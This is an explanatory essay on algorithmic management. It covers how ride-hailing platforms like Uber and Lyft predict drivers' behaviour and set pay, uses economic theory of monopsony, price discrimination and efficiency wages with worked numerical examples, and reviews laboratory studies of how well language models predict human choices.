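# Power asymmetries when AI systems model people far better than people model them: the evidence from algorithmic management

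## What platforms know about workers and what workers can see

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do all or part of a manager's work: assigning jobs, monitoring, rating, setting pay and dismissing workers. It has gone furthest on work platforms, companies such as Uber, Lyft and Deliveroo whose apps match customers with drivers and couriers. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), and the practice has spread from ride-hailing and food delivery to cleaning, care work and translation. The platform logs what each worker does, often for years, while the worker sees only what the app shows on a phone. This usually creates a prediction asymmetry, in which the platform can forecast the worker's behaviour much better than the worker can forecast the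 platform's. The asymmetry doesn't necessarily lower pay, since a company may use a good forecast only to find a driver quickly.

### One offer from both sides

Ride-hailing shows the mechanism most plainly because each job starts with an offer that a driver can accept or decline. *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* (Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lyft generates these offers. Every few seconds in each region, its dispatch software scores every feasible pairing of a waiting passenger and an idle driver. The factors include predicted pickup time, trip duration, pay and how much of the driver's time is in use. The software then chooses which drivers to notify. A driver gets at most one offer at a time and has a fixed window, for example ten or twenty seconds, to respond. Until the driver answers or the window closes, the software does not consider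 that driver for any other trip.

Drivers can refuse rides, so the model also needs the probability that a given driver will accept a given ride. If the software offers each ride to one driver at a time, the expected value of an offer is the score multiplied by that probability. Suppose one driver scores 10 for a trip and accepts such trips 40 per cent of the time, while another scores 7 and accepts 80 per cent. The expected values are 4 and 5.6, so the driver with the lower score gets the offer. Ekbatani and colleagues also study a version that, for fairness or simplicity, assumes the same average probability for every driver. In that version, the driver who scores 10 comes first, whatever their history of refusals. The companion paper, *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft I* (Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2026), notes that ride-hailing platforms have lately put more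 emphasis on methods that do not penalise drivers for how they respond. Both papers simplify Lyft's real system, so they do not establish which version applies to its drivers.

Uber has extensive records on which to base such estimates. Its privacy notice for drivers and couriers (Uber, 2026) lists precise location whenever the app is running, even in the background; earnings, ratings, and acceptance and cancellation rates; dates and times of app use; chat logs; and phone-sensor readings that register harsh braking, speeding and handling of the phone. Uber keeps location and trip data for seven years. It also knows the passenger's price for every trip, because it sets that price. And it estimates demand as it changes. Uber's *Upfront Fares, explained* lists how busy the area and the destination are, and how likely the driver is to get another trip quickly, among the inputs to a fare.

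Where Uber uses upfront fares, the driver's screen shows only a few details of the same trip: the destination, the time and distance to the pickup and drop-off points, and the pay, including any surge supplement for high demand. It does not show what the passenger pays. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) report in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* that Uber forbids its British drivers to ask passengers what they paid. Since about the end of 2024, the app has shown these drivers Uber's average share for each week, but not its share of single trips.

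Drivers have little time to weigh even this limited information. In Sharp's *The human price of dynamic pay*, a collection of eleven workers' accounts for the Trades Union Congress, the British union federation, one London driver described a six-second countdown. A campaigning body chose to publish these accounts, but drivers in *Rideshare Transparency* (Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) similarly complained that they had too little information and time to make an informed decision. The amount on the screen can also mislead. One driver in that study earned about $13 on a trip that involved an hour in traffic.

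### How an answer becomes data

A platform would most like to learn from a driver's answers the driver's reservation pay, the lowest pay at which they would accept a particular job. It cannot observe this figure directly, but it can estimate it from which offers the driver accepts. If a driver refuses a cross-town trip at £9 and accepts a similar one at £11, the figure probably lies somewhere between. Several hundred answers narrow the range and allow separate estimates by hour, district and length of trip. The estimates are noisy because drivers also refuse trips out of fatigue, or because of traffic or the direction of the trip, and the platform may record only whether they accepted, refused or let the offer lapse. Still, each answer can update the estimate behind the next offer. The driver learns much less from the exchange, seeing only the price offered for one more trip and not what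 other drivers turned down.

Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors in February 2024 that the company learns which trips drivers want from the ones they accept and refuse. According to Insider Monkey's *Uber Technologies, Inc. (NYSE:UBER) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*, he said drivers were "quite idiosyncratic" in their preferences and that Uber had moved from flat rates to "point estimates for every single trip based on the driver". He presented the aim as better matching, with shorter waits for passengers and trips that drivers prefer.

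His words would also fit personalised pay, where workers are paid differently for the same job based on data about each of them. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, the legal scholar Veena Dubal (2023) uses the term "algorithmic wage discrimination" for the wider practice of using granular data to produce hourly pay that is variable, unpredictable and personal. Uber's own documents don't settle whether it does this. Its privacy notice lists account, location and trip data as inputs to fares, and elsewhere counts acceptance rates as trip data. Yet the passage on how Uber calculates an upfront fare mentions driving conditions, similar destinations, demand, tolls, surge pricing and promotions, and nothing about the individual driver. Kala (2025) conjectures that Uber treats frequent refusals as a sign of higher reservation pay (the least a driver will accept), and tests this by examining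 whether a change in Uber's pay system affected drivers differently depending on how often they refuse.

### From a published rate to upfront pricing

A published tariff leaves little room for personalised pay on a single trip. When Uber started in Britain, it charged by distance and duration and took a fixed commission, 20 per cent at first and later 25. Vladimir, who has driven for Uber in London since 2016, told Sharp that he could put the mileage and time into Excel and calculate exactly what he would get. Uber replaced this system with what British drivers call dynamic pricing and Uber's American pages call upfront fares, in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the country by that summer. Under upfront pricing, the platform sets the customer's price and the worker's pay separately for each job, with no fixed rate or commission linking them.

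With a 25 per cent commission, a £20 fare pays the driver £15, and if high demand lets the platform charge £24, the driver gets £18. Once the driver's pay is no longer tied to the fare, the platform can charge £24 and still pay £15. Its take rate, the share of the customer's payment that it keeps, then rises from 25 to 37.5 per cent. It can also pay £18, or pay £25 and lose money on the trip. Only records of actual trips, which researchers later collected from drivers, can show what Uber chose. Upfront pricing does not by itself tailor pay to the individual driver, since a platform could price each trip separately and offer the same amount to any driver nearby.

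Uber introduced upfront fares in a few US cities in 2021. At the launch, it told drivers in *More choice on trip requests* that fares on short trips would generally go up and fares on long trips would go down. When The Markup asked for all the factors in the calculation, a spokesman gave a list including base fares, estimated length and duration, demand at the destination and surge pricing, but did not explain how the algorithm uses them to set a fare (*Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities*, 2022). In March 2025 Uber announced a wider expansion, and *More transparency with Upfront Fares* (2025) explained that it would no longer post time and distance rates in the places that changed over. Uber still pays drivers by the minute and mile in other cities.

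The title of that announcement has some basis. Under the old system, drivers often accepted a trip without knowing its destination, and Khosrowshahi called this the number one issue that drivers raised. With upfront pricing, drivers could see more about the trip they were offered, but they lost the formula they could have used to check their pay or predict future pay.

### Scores, targets and removal

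Uber also keeps several running scores on each driver. Uber's *Fairness in the driver seat* shows a sample profile screen with four of them: a 90 per cent acceptance rate, a passenger rating of 4.90, a 4 per cent cancellation rate and an 87 per cent score for driving.

Uber tells drivers that they may decline requests, but it has at times used their acceptance rate, the share of offers they take, to decide which trip details they see. According to Uber's *Upcoming changes to the driver app*, it restricted advance trip details in California so that only drivers who had accepted five of their last ten requests were sure to see the fare, destination and distance. Drivers who declined the most requests therefore had the least information when deciding whether to accept a trip. Uber said it made the change because pickup times had increased by 56 per cent.

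Many drivers suspect a further penalty for refusing jobs. In a workshop that Binns and colleagues held, one driver wondered whether the system was ignoring him because he had refused two jobs in a row, and decided he had better accept the next one whether it suited him or not. Uber's *Matching riders with drivers* puts location first among the factors in matching and does not mention acceptance rates, though Uber adds that it may test functionality and pricing in ways the page does not describe. The Lyft model with individual acceptance probabilities shows that a platform could, with little technical difficulty, produce such an effect without intending to punish anyone. A driver having a quiet hour cannot tell whether the cause is this effect or a shortage of passengers.

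Incentive targets also affect which offers drivers accept. Uber pays bonuses called Quests, separate from fares, for completing a set number of trips. A driver two trips short of a bonus has reason to accept an offer that would otherwise be too low. *When Big Brother Is Your Boss*, a hostile account in The Nation, describes drivers as "constantly pinged with reminders of goals".

Platforms can deactivate workers by suspending or permanently removing their accounts, which ends their access to work. Uber sets a minimum average rating in each city and can remove drivers who fall below it; in the United States the average covers the last 500 ratings. According to Uber's *Understanding why drivers and delivery people can lose access to their accounts*, the most common grounds are expired documents and failed identity checks, which compare a selfie taken by the driver with the profile photo. Other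 grounds include safety complaints and suspected fraud. For couriers, Uber counts an unusually high number of cancellations after acceptance as fraud. In most cases a worker can ask Uber for a review.

In many countries, an employee dismissed on such grounds could challenge the decision in a court or tribunal, and could claim the minimum wage for hours on duty. But these rights depend on employment status, and platforms have generally engaged their workers as self-employed. Britain has an intermediate category, "worker", which carries a right to the minimum wage and holiday pay but not an employee's protection against unfair dismissal. In 2021 its Supreme Court held that Uber's drivers were workers in this sense. The court also agreed that working time includes waiting for a request with the app on. Binns and colleagues report that Uber still pays only for the time from accepting a trip to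 finishing it, so an extra driver waiting for a request costs the company almost nothing.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive sets rules for determining who is an employee and establishes rights to information about automated systems and to human review of significant decisions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Only four did so on time, according to Stawiska (*Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*, 2026).

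### Beyond the platforms

Ordinary employers use software of this kind too. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 tools for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. In the United States, 90 per cent of managers report that their firm has at least one, compared with an average of 79 per cent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 per cent in Japan. These figures are high partly because they include tools that only allocate schedules or record working time, with or without AI. Tools that evaluate workers, which come closer to what platforms do, are much rarer outside the United States, at 35 per cent in the four European countries and 11 per cent in Japan. Among managers who use any of the tools, 27 per cent see a problem in being unable to follow the logic of the software's decisions,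 so managers do not always understand the system either.

In conventional workplaces, monitoring usually affects pay through payroll and scheduling software. The Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026) describes the process. Timekeeping and monitoring tools record events such as clock-ins, breaks and performance flags, and payroll systems combine these with the employer's pay rules. A threshold or model then triggers an edit to recorded hours, an automatic deduction, or a loss of eligibility for a bonus. A worker may see a smaller sum without seeing which rule produced it. How common this is remains uncertain. In *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages through 'surveillance pay'*, Equitable Growth audited 500 vendors of AI labour-management products and concluded that employers in health care, customer service, logistics and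 retail are adopting such systems. However, a vendor audit is better evidence of which products are on sale than of how many workers' wages they change.

### Data, skill and the power to change the rules

A platform's advantage over its workers has three parts, and a remedy for one may leave the others unchanged. The first is a gap in data. Uber knows what each passenger pays and how every driver answers trip offers, while a driver has only a personal trip history and whatever colleagues share. The law can narrow this gap. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), workers in the EU and Britain can make a data access request, which legally requires an organisation to give them a copy of the personal data it holds about them. Binns and colleagues analysed trips obtained through such requests on behalf of 258 drivers.

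Platforms would still predict better than workers if both had the same records, because turning records into forecasts takes models, computing power and many trials. Khosrowshahi told investors that Uber makes more of these estimates than anyone else, so its algorithms would learn more and become more accurate. He was comparing Uber with rival companies, and a driver working alone is even further behind.

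Platforms would have more power than workers to change the rules even if both had the same information. Vladimir could predict his pay to the penny, but that skill became useless when Uber withdrew the formula. In 2025, Uber told American drivers in its announcement that they could not switch back to the old system.

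## What economic theory says about bargaining with someone who can predict you

Employers could pay people less than their work was worth long before software could predict what anyone would accept. Economists call this power monopsony. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) measures it by how many workers a firm would lose if it cut pay and nothing else changed. In a perfectly competitive market, the firm would lose all of them. If it would lose 20 per cent of its workers after a 10 per cent cut, the elasticity of labour supply to that firm is 2. Most estimates fall between 1 and 4. Although the word "monopsony" suggests a single buyer of labour, a firm can have this power even with many rivals, because workers know about only some of the jobs on offer and don't regard those jobs as interchangeable.

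Kline (2025), in *Labor Market Monopsony*, attributes employers' power over wages to the fact that workers differ in their alternatives and employers cannot see those alternatives well. This poor information also limits how much employers can take. An employer that has to offer everyone the same rate must set it high enough to attract some fairly reluctant workers, so it pays that rate even to people who would have accepted less. Those people lose this protection when the employer can better predict what each worker would accept.

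### One trip at four levels of prediction

Suppose a trip is worth £20 to a platform before it pays the driver. The lowest pay that nearby drivers would accept is spread evenly between £6 and £16. The platform knows this range but not each driver's minimum, so it offers everyone the same rate.

The platform's best rate is £13. Seven in ten drivers accept, and the platform keeps £7 from each trip they take, or £4.90 per trip offered. Raising the rate to £14 would attract another tenth of the drivers and bring in £6 from each, adding 60p per trip offered. But paying an extra pound to the 70 per cent who would have accepted anyway would cost 70p. In Kline's notation, the best rate w satisfies f(w) × (p − w) = F(w), where p is what the trip is worth, F(w) is the share of drivers who accept, and f(w) is how much that share grows with each extra pound. At £13 both sides equal 0.7. The elasticity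 there is about 1.9, close to the median of roughly 2 that Caldwell and colleagues report, so this imaginary platform has about as much power as a typical employer in the research.

A driver's gain is the pay minus the driver's reservation pay. Among drivers who accept £13, this gain ranges from £0 to £7 and averages £3.50. The average across all trips offered, including those refused, is £2.45.

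Now suppose the platform can tell from its data whether a driver is in the lower half of the range, from £6 to £11, or the upper half. Its best offer is £11 to drivers in the lower half, all of whom accept, and £15.50 to those in the upper half, nine in ten of whom accept. With finer data, the platform can use five bands, each £2 wide, and its best offer is the top of each band. With perfect prediction, it offers each driver exactly their reservation pay, on the usual assumption that an indifferent driver accepts.

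| What the platform can tell | Offers | Share accepted | Platform's gain per trip offered | Drivers' gain per trip offered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overall range | £13 | 70% | £4.90 | £2.45 | £7.35 |
| Which of two bands | £11 or £15.50 | 95% | £6.53 | £2.26 | £8.79 |
| Which of five bands | £8, £10, £12, £14 or £16 | 100% | £8.00 | £1.00 | £9.00 |
| Each driver's reservation pay | £6 to £16 | 100% | £9.00 | £0 | £9.00 |

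The total rises because drivers turn down fewer worthwhile trips, but the drivers' share falls from a third to zero.

With two bands, the drivers' average hardly changes, but individual drivers fare very differently. Those with the weakest alternatives, whose reservation pay is below £11, all lose £2 a trip. Most of the others gain, because the platform now offers them £15.50 instead of £13. Finer sorting then takes away those gains.

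Kline divides an employer's profit from perfect prediction into two parts. The platform makes £4.10 more per trip offered than it did with a single rate. Of this, £2.45 comes from paying less to drivers who would have worked anyway, and £1.65 comes from trips that drivers used to refuse. So about three-fifths of the extra profit is a transfer from drivers, and the rest is new value.

Uber's chief executive described estimates tailored to the driver as a way to get better matches and shorter waits. In the example he would be right, since refusals fall from 30 per cent to none, but drivers would also have lost everything they used to gain. Figures on acceptance or waiting times are therefore not enough to tell whether pay rose or fell.

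Researchers have already turned the textbook calculation into working methods. *Preference-aware compensation policies for crowdsourced on-demand services* (2025) uses a model of which offers gig workers accept to derive the offers that maximise profit. In simulations with real ride-hailing data, the method improved the platform's performance by 8 per cent when workers had weak preferences about location and by 20 per cent when they had strong ones.

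### Sorting that helps the people it sorts

The drivers in the table lose because of how the platform sorted them, and other ways of sorting would have had different results. *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2013) works out the full range of possible outcomes when a monopolist sells to consumers. The result also applies to an employer buying labour, with the employer in the monopolist's place and workers in the consumers'.

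Three limits hold however the platform sorts. Drivers can't gain less than £0, because they can refuse. The platform can't gain less than £4.90, because it can always ignore its data and offer everyone £13. The two gains together can't exceed £9, the total when every trip goes ahead. Bergemann and colleagues proved that every division within these limits results from some way of sorting. Drivers could therefore average as much as £4.10 a trip, well above the £2.45 they get when the platform knows nothing about them individually.

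For example, out of 100 drivers, 50 might take a £20 trip for £8 and the other 50 only for £16. If the platform pays everyone the same rate, it offers £8 and makes £12 on each of 50 trips, or £600 in total. Offering £16 would make it £4 on each of 100 trips, or £400. So the first 50 drivers get the least they would accept, the other 50 don't take the trip, and no driver gains anything.

Now suppose the platform can see a crude label that puts all 50 reluctant drivers in one group with 25 of the willing ones, and the other 25 willing drivers in a second group. In the mixed group, the platform earns £300 whether it pays £16 and makes £4 on each of 75 trips, or pays £8 and makes £12 on each of 25. With one fewer willing driver in that group, it would earn more by paying £16. If it pays £16 there and £8 in the second group, all 100 trips go ahead, the 25 willing drivers in the mixed group gain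 £8 each, and the platform still makes £600. With perfect prediction, the platform would make £800 and the drivers would again gain nothing.

The label helps drivers because it is too vague to separate willing drivers from reluctant ones in the larger group. Sorting people into groups can help or hurt them a lot. In an example from Bergemann and colleagues, equal numbers of buyers value a product at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the seller's best single price gives buyers an average gain of 0.6. Depending on how the buyers are sorted, that gain can double without reducing the seller's profit or fall to zero without increasing it.

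The result has mostly held up in later work. *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (2026) found counterexamples to a secondary claim about sortings that use only one group for each price, but not to the main theorem. *The Limits of Price Discrimination with a Bayesian Seller* (2026) gives a case where buyers gain nothing from a single price and sorting makes both buyers and the seller better off.

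Drivers benefit from the favourable sorting only if somebody chooses it. Bergemann and colleagues imagine an internet company that holds data on consumers and releases it to sellers in the way that serves consumers best. On a work platform, the company that holds the data also sets the pay, and it would rather have £800 than £600. The favourable sorting also treats identical people differently, since half of the willing drivers get £16 and half get £8. As Bergemann and colleagues point out, people would still have an incentive to misreport what they would accept.

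A regulator could in principle restrict which data a platform uses to set pay, but choosing the right restriction is hard. *Good Data and Bad Data* (2025) considers a regulator who can allow or forbid a seller to collect more data but doesn't know how much the seller would learn. The paper identifies the markets in which any extra information raises a weighted sum of the buyers' and seller's gains, and those in which any extra information lowers it. A cautious regulator would allow data collection only in the first kind of market. In the remaining markets, the effect depends on what the seller learns, so theory alone can't determine whether more data would help.

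### What a worker loses by not knowing the offers

Workers' ignorance of the platform also harms them, separately from what the platform knows about them, even when pay isn't personalised.

Suppose a platform sends every driver random offers of £8 or £16, each equally likely. Waiting for each offer, including the first, costs the driver £1 in time and fuel. A driver who accepts the first offer earns £12 on average, or £11 after the cost of one wait. A driver who holds out for £16 waits for two offers on average and keeps £14, which is £3 more per trip.

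Another driver faces the same offers but believes that £16 comes up only one time in ten. If the driver holds out for £16, they can expect ten waits at £1 each, which leaves £6. If they refuse the £8 and take whatever comes next, they can expect £8.80 less £1 for the wait, or £7.80. Both are worse than £8, so taking the £8 is the right decision given that belief. The same is true for anyone who puts the chance of £16 below one in eight.

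The two drivers may have the same car, bills and dislike of traffic, but the informed driver's reservation pay is £14 and the pessimist's is £7.80, because the least a person will accept depends on what they think they could get by waiting. Kline lists workers' misperceptions of pay elsewhere as one reason they differ in what they will accept. In *An Information-Based Theory of Monopsony Power*, Cheremukhin and Restrepo-Echavarria derive employers' power over pay partly from the cost of information in job search, which limits how precisely workers can target their applications.

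The two asymmetries can also reinforce each other. If a platform estimates reservation pay from past answers, and the pessimist repeatedly accepts £8, the platform could correctly conclude that this driver will accept low pay, without knowing why. If it then personalised its offers, the driver would see fewer at £16, and the driver's mistaken belief would start to come true.

A driver would soon correct a belief this wrong if the offers came from a fixed mixture, because the chance of seeing £16 no more than once in ten offers is about one in a hundred. But real offers vary by hour, district and weather, and the platform can change the mixture at any time, so past offers are a much poorer guide than in the example. Only data from real drivers can show how far they misjudge their offers. Telling them the odds might not restore the full £3, since the platform could change its offers in response.

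### Monitoring and the premium for effort

Employers can use data to predict what a worker will accept, and also to detect whether the worker is doing the job properly. *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) models how this monitoring affects pay, starting from an employer who can't observe effort perfectly. If the job pays no more than the worker could get elsewhere, losing it is no punishment, and the worker may as well shirk. The employer therefore pays more, so that the worker would be worse off if fired.

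A worker who shirks avoids the cost of effort now but runs a risk of being caught and losing the difference between having the job and being unemployed. Shirking does not pay if that expected loss is at least as large as the saving. Shapiro and Stiglitz work out both values and arrive at the no-shirking condition:

w ≥ z + e + e(a + b + r)/q

Here w is the wage, z is income while unemployed, and e is the worker's cost of effort in money. The employer catches shirkers at rate q, unemployed people find jobs at rate a, and jobs end for reasons other than shirking at rate b. The worker's discount rate, r, measures how much more the present counts than the future. The first two terms, z + e, only compensate the worker for giving up unemployment income and making an effort. The last term is the premium. It rises with a, because dismissal hardly hurts someone who will soon find another job, and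 with b, because a job that may end anyway is less worth protecting. It falls as q rises.

The premium falls quickly as detection gets faster. In one example, a worker gets £200 a week when unemployed, and effort costs them £60 a week. Unemployed people find work at a rate of 10 per cent a week, jobs end for other reasons at a rate of 2 per cent a week, and r is small enough over a week to ignore. The premium is then £60 × 0.12, divided by q. If a shirker goes undetected for twenty weeks on average, q is 0.05, the premium is £144 and the wage is £404. If detection takes four weeks, the premium is £28.80. If it takes one week, the premium is £7.20 and the wage is £267.20 for the same effort.

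Workers who already had jobs earn less, but workers as a group don't lose all of this difference. Cheaper labour leads firms to hire more, which benefits unemployed people who wanted work at the going wage. As unemployment falls, people who lose a job find another sooner, which raises *a* and restores part of the premium.

The model fits hourly jobs in warehouses or call centres better than ride-hailing, where a driver who does nothing earns nothing. On a platform it applies mainly to conduct that pay per trip does not enforce, such as driving carefully or not cancelling after accepting. It also assumes that employers never dismiss an honest worker by mistake, though one can add such mistakes by raising b. If wrongful removals ended a further 2 per cent of jobs each week, the premium in the example would have to rise by a sixth to keep workers honest. That gives employers a reason to avoid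 false accusations, but a weak one where monitoring is good, because a sixth of the premium is £1.20 when detection takes a week.

Caldwell and colleagues combine the theory behind this premium with monopsony and find that the need to motivate workers can hold pay above the level that an employer with market power would otherwise choose. In their version, the premium is the cost of effort divided by the probability of detection, so better monitoring shrinks it and leaves the employer freer to lower pay. But in one variant, where the employer cannot screen applicants, a higher wage can attract so many people who would shirk that the employer prefers to pay less than it would without the effort problem.

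### Offers that look better than they are

Both drivers in the waiting example chose sensibly given what they believed. A platform with enough data might also learn which mistakes people make and profit from them. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) models this for consumers. A platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products at a price. Some low-quality products are "glossy", meaning their faults do not show at first. The gloss wears off at some rate, and only then can the user begin to discover them.

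The comparison is between a platform that knows as little as the user about which products are glossy and one that has learned this from the behaviour of similar users. In the second case, the user does not realise the platform knows, and so infers nothing from which product it chooses to show.

The effect of a platform's knowledge about its users depends on how long poor products keep looking good to them. If the appeal fades quickly, pushing these products isn't profitable, so the platform does better by guiding users to good ones, and both sides gain from its knowledge. If the appeal lasts, the platform earns more by offering the poor products, and users end up worse off than when it knew nothing. When the appeal lasts long enough, adding more products increases the harm, because the platform has more poor products that look good to choose from.

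Acemoglu and colleagues do not discuss workers, but a job can be glossy in the same sense if its pay is visible at once and its drawbacks appear later. A driver who gets stuck in traffic learns of that drawback the same evening and may recognise the next such offer. Wear on the car, or a slightly higher share of empty return journeys, may take months to notice. If the model applies to jobs, a platform's knowledge would do harm where the drawbacks are slow to appear. The model is not evidence that any platform uses its knowledge this way when it picks trips.

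The result also depends on users being naive. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if users treated any departure from the most promising product as a sign of manipulation, the platform could not use its extra knowledge at all. Drivers who distrusted unusually attractive offers would get some of that protection, but they would also refuse some good trips. In *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu (2021) wrote that there was no conclusive evidence that the harms he discussed, including manipulation, were imminent or substantial.

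### Rivals, pay floors, quitting and error

The £0 in the last row of the table is correct only if drivers have nowhere else to go, no law sets a minimum, they keep driving however little they gain, and the forecast is perfect. If any of these conditions doesn't hold, drivers get something back.

Suppose first that every driver also has a rival app open, and that it reliably pays £12 for the same trip. No driver will then accept less than £12, even one who would otherwise have taken £6. A platform with perfect prediction has to match the rival for these drivers, and drivers' average gain rises from nothing to £1.80 per trip offered. This protection depends on drivers having the second app, on the rival having a trip for them at that moment, and on the rival's own pay policy. Acemoglu (2021) argues in a presentation on data and market power that when a firm with better data charges its customers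 more, its competitors may be able to charge more as well. The equivalent in a labour market would be the rival cutting its £12 once the first platform pays less. *Harms of AI* also suggests that promoting competition probably would not be enough by itself.

A pay floor has the same effect as a reliable rival but doesn't depend on one. If the law sets a minimum of £13 for the trip, the rate the platform used to post, drivers who would accept less get £13 and the rest get their reservation pay. The drivers' average gain returns to £2.45. The platform still makes £6.55, well above the £4.90 it made before it could predict anyone, because it keeps the profit on trips that drivers used to refuse. The regulator can set a floor without knowing whether or how the platform personalises pay, but it needs a rough idea of what trips are worth, since the platform would stop offering this one if the floor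 were £21.

Over a longer period, drivers' ability to quit limits how much the platform can take. Reservation pay for a single trip covers fuel and time but not insurance, the licence or car payments, which the driver owes whether or not the trip goes ahead. Suppose these come to £50 a week and the driver gets 40 trip offers. To stay in the business, the driver then needs an average gain of £1.25 per offer. If the driver's reservation pay varies from trip to trip across the range in the example, sorting into two bands leaves the driver enough, but sorting into five doesn't. A platform that plans beyond the current week would therefore stop short of taking everything, unless it can cheaply replace the drivers who leave. Economists have used the platforms' own data to measure how strongly drivers respond to pay.

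Ideas of fairness restrain many conventional employers. Caldwell and colleagues describe a study of a national retailer in which workers' decisions to quit depended strongly on how their pay compared with that of close co-workers, but only weakly on how it compared with the market. An employer whose staff compare payslips therefore takes a risk if it pays each of them the least they would accept. Drivers who see only their own offers are less able to compare pay.

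There is evidence that employers with power over pay do not always use it to personalise pay. In *Bidding for Talent*, Roussille and Scuderi (2026) tested competing models of how firms set pay, using data from an American job-search platform in a high-wage market. They rejected models in which firms tailor offers to each worker's alternatives. In the model they fitted, firms pay nearly everyone the same proportion below what their work is worth, 19.5 per cent on average. But these were many separate firms recruiting for skilled jobs, and they had nothing like a ride-hailing platform's record of hundreds of answers from each worker.

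Finally, forecasts are imprecise, and workers earn more because of it. If the platform's estimate of a driver's reservation pay can be off by up to £1 in either direction, its best offer is usually the estimate plus £1, because overpaying by a pound costs it less than losing a trip that may be worth £10, and an offer even a penny too low loses the trip. Drivers then gain £1 on average, the same as with five bands. With an error of up to 50p, they would gain 50p. In this simple case, any reduction in the maximum error reduces the drivers' average gain by the same amount.

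## Laboratory tests of how well machines predict people and people predict machines

How much drivers gain from a platform's imprecise forecasts depends on how large the errors are. Psychologists and computer scientists have measured how well software predicts people, though mostly with survey answers and simple games rather than job offers. They have also measured how well people predict language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

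### Predicting what people say about themselves

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015), an early comparison of software and human judges, studied 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. A computer model estimated the volunteers' scores from their Facebook Likes, and their Facebook friends judged them by questionnaire. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the friends' judgements had a correlation of 0.49. According to a Stanford University announcement (2015), only a person's spouse came close to the model's accuracy. The model's lead over friends was modest, since Likes accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in scores and friends' judgements for about 24 per cent. But the model required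 no acquaintance with the volunteers, only records that Facebook already held.

Language models can attempt almost any question about a person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, used an AI to interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They then gave a language model each transcript and instructed it to answer as that person would. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, an American survey of attitudes, the model chose the person's own answer 69 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for random guessing. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their earlier answers 81 per cent of the time. The study therefore reports that the model was 85 per cent as accurate as the participants themselves (69 divided by 81).

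In a 2026 revision, the researchers used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gave it survey answers as well as the interviews. In a check on 200 participants, the model's answers matched the person's 73 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent when it had only demographic details. Participants matched their own answers 80 per cent of the time, which left little room for improvement.

The same simulations predicted choices poorly when money was at stake. The participants had played five economic games for real payments, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with someone else. Park and colleagues put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave a typical error of 0.28. The simulations' errors ranged from 0.27 to 0.29, and simulations given the full interview did no better than those given only a few demographic facts. When participants played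 again two weeks later, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21, so the simulations missed some stable behaviour. The researchers say the simulations failed partly because the model's choices were closer than people's to whatever would earn the most. Training a model on the participants' own responses cut the error to 0.24, but that model gave nearly everyone the same answer, so it would be useless for telling people apart.

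### Predicting the next choice

A platform has records of how each worker responded to similar offers, which are better evidence than an interview about the worker's life. The closest laboratory equivalent is Centaur, a model introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built it by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on data from 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made 10.7 million choices. Many of these experiments involve choosing repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards. The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. It had to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened in the session so far.

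Each model's score is its average penalty across choices. The penalty for one choice is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person then made, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, equivalent to giving every actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent. Models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment averaged 0.56 (about 57 per cent), and Llama without the extra training averaged 0.58 (56 per cent). Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment, though its predictions were still far from certain.

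In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) questioned what Centaur had learned. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order always to answer J. Centaur still predicted people better than the specialised models on all four. When they deleted everything except the past choices, it still did better on two. They concluded that Centaur does not truly understand the task and relies on superficial patterns in the data, which could include people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers. However, its accuracy fell each time, so it was making some use of the missing text.

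Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, used smaller models trained on the same data and removed information more selectively from more than two dozen experiments. They kept the choices but hid the details of what participants had seen and their feedback. The models lost about three-quarters of what they had learned and did worse than chance, so past choices alone do not explain their accuracy.

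A platform can profit from a pattern in a driver's answers even if its software does not model the reasons behind it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that predicting behaviour is different from explaining it. This is an objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but not as a forecasting tool.

Another criticism is more relevant to pay. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, used a game with two options, one paying out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and swapped the odds halfway through. Someone who predicts that players will always repeat their last choice will be right most of the time, but will be wrong whenever they switch. The researchers then had Centaur play the game by itself instead of predicting another player's next move. It adapted only weakly after the swap, and in some runs it never adapted. Binz and colleagues had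 found that Centaur explored and scored much as people do when it played a different game alone, but Namazova and colleagues found that it failed to reproduce how people's choices in that game change with the number of turns left.

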